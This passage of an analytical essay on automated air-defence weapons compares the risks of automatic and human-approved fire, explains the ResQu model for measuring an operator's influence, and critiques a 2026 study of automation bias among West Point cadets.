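Another reply is that leaving the decision to fire with people also leads to deaths. USS Stark lost 37 sailors in a 1987 attack while its Phalanx gun was in standby. A study of shootdowns leaves out cases like this, in which a weapon did not fire when it was needed.

People also shoot down the wrong aircraft without an automated weapon. Bode and Watts describe their cases as representative of others, including Korean Air Lines flight 007 in 1983. But a Soviet fighter pilot shot down that airliner, so it is a poor example of how automated air defence affects operators.

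To compare the two dangers, one could estimate the lives that automatic fire saves and the lives it costs:

lives saved = attacks × extra share of attacks stopped × deaths per hit

lives lost = friendly or civilian flights × extra risk of a mistaken shot × deaths per mistake

Suppose a ship faces two missiles, each of which would kill 20 people if it hit. Automatic mode would stop 80% of such missiles and a crew approving each shot would stop 30%, so automatic mode saves 2 × 0.5 × 20 = 20 lives on average. Suppose also that 1,000 friendly aircraft pass the ship, and that automatic mode adds one mistaken shot for every 5,000 passes, killing two people each time. It then causes 1,000 × (1/5,000) × 2 = 0.4 extra deaths on average, far fewer than the 20 lives saved, so these assumptions strongly favour automatic fire.

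Now suppose a long-range battery offers the same protection but stands under a route that carries 10,000 airliners, each with 200 people aboard. If its extra risk of a mistake is one in 100,000 for each airliner, the expected number of extra deaths is 10,000 × (1/100,000) × 200 = 20. That removes the advantage, even though the error rate is 20 times lower. The crew of a long-range battery also usually has more time, so automatic fire would probably stop fewer extra missiles than assumed here.

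All of these numbers are invented. To get real ones, militaries would have to record every engagement, near miss and veto. The sum also gives passengers and sailors equal weight, although the law gives civilians special protection. The sum is still a better basis for choosing a firing mode than a general feeling that people or machines are safer.

### Measuring how much the operator contributes

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, offer a way to measure whether an operator has any real influence. They calculate how much uncertainty about the final decision remains once the machine's advice is known; if none remains, the operator has added nothing.

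The model uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a decision to fire that happens with probability *p*, the entropy is:

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

It is zero when the outcome is certain and reaches its maximum of 1 when firing and holding fire are equally likely. If *Y* is the machine's classification of an object and *Z* is the final decision, the operator's share of responsibility is:

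Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

The numerator is the average uncertainty about the decision remaining after the machine has given its advice, and the denominator is the uncertainty before that advice. The ratio ranges from 0, where the advice fully determines the decision, to 1, where the advice has no effect on it.

Take an operator who sees 1,000 tracks. The machine flags 100 of them as targets, and the operator fires at 98 of those and at none of the other 900. For the flagged tracks, the chance of a refusal is 2%, which gives an entropy of 0.141. For the rest it is zero, because the operator always holds fire. Averaging over all the tracks gives:

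*H*(*Z* | *Y*) = 0.1 × 0.141 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.0141

The operator fires at 98 of the 1,000 tracks, so *p* is 0.098 and *H*(*Z*) is 0.463. The operator's share is 0.0141 / 0.463, or about 3%.

| Alarms refused out of 100 | Operator's share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 3% |
| 20 | 18% |
| 50 | 35% |

Douer and Meyer find that a sensible operator should have little influence when the machine is much better than the operator at distinguishing targets from other objects. The operator's share of influence falls below 20% once the machine is more than twice as good, by a standard measure of detection ability, and is close to zero once it is more than three times as good. They conclude that simply requiring a human in the loop can be misleading, because a person may be blamed for outcomes they barely affected.

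An operator with a low score may still be doing the job well. In the example, the two alarms the operator refused might have been the only ones caused by friendly jets among the 100, in which case the operator did the job perfectly. Someone who refused two alarms at random would also score 3%. The model measures the operator's influence but not whether that influence was good, so a fair assessment would also need to record how many refusals were correct.

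The model also leaves out the people who chose the machine's settings. If an officer spent a week narrowing a gun's parameters, that work would not count as human control, because the model attributes everything in the machine's classification to the machine. The model therefore measures the operator's contribution well but human control as a whole poorly.

Douer and Meyer also assume that the operator is rational and knows how reliable the machine is, and they ignore time. Their model can therefore give the same score to an operator who must approve a shot and one who can only veto it. The difference matters in a real engagement if the operator freezes or looks away, because the weapon will then fire unless it needs approval.

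### An experiment with military cadets

The model describes how an ideal operator would treat a machine's advice. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested how real people treat it. Horowitz worked on the Pentagon's 2023 directive, so he has some stake in whether trained people can supervise such systems.

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, took part in a survey experiment. The researchers compared them with 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university. The comparison group came from a nine-country survey that two of the researchers had run in 2022.

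Participants used the shape of a pictured aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they completed ten timed rounds of either seven or ten seconds each. In most rounds they then received advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

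The main results come from the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could check the answer for themselves.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch when the AI's advice was right | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The percentages are shares of all these rounds, including those in which the advice was right and so could not have misled anyone. For rounds with wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues estimate that the advice misled cadets 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice score. By this estimate, the cadets were less than half as prone to this form of automation bias.

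The cadets were also much better at the task. In the practice rounds they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, hardly better than guessing between two answers. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The difference in how the two groups responded to advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, so skill may not explain all of it, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. The study cannot show that military training caused the difference, as the researchers acknowledge.

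They call the bottom row of the table "algorithm aversion", meaning an unjustified reluctance to follow a machine. That label seems too strong. The advice was right in roughly half the rounds, so 44% of all rounds amounts to the great majority of the rounds with correct advice. Many participants must already have had the correct answer and had no reason to switch. The authors' historical example of aversion is also doubtful. They write that Aegis correctly identified the Iran Air flight as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the Navy's inquiry found that the system could not identify types of aircraft.

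The most encouraging result for air defence is that cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, while the description made almost no difference to the public. People who adjust their trust in this way could make good use of a warning that IFF is failing. But the cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes, and each piece of advice came with a prompt to reconsider. A Patriot crew may watch a system that is right for weeks before it makes an error, and the display may not show when that happens.
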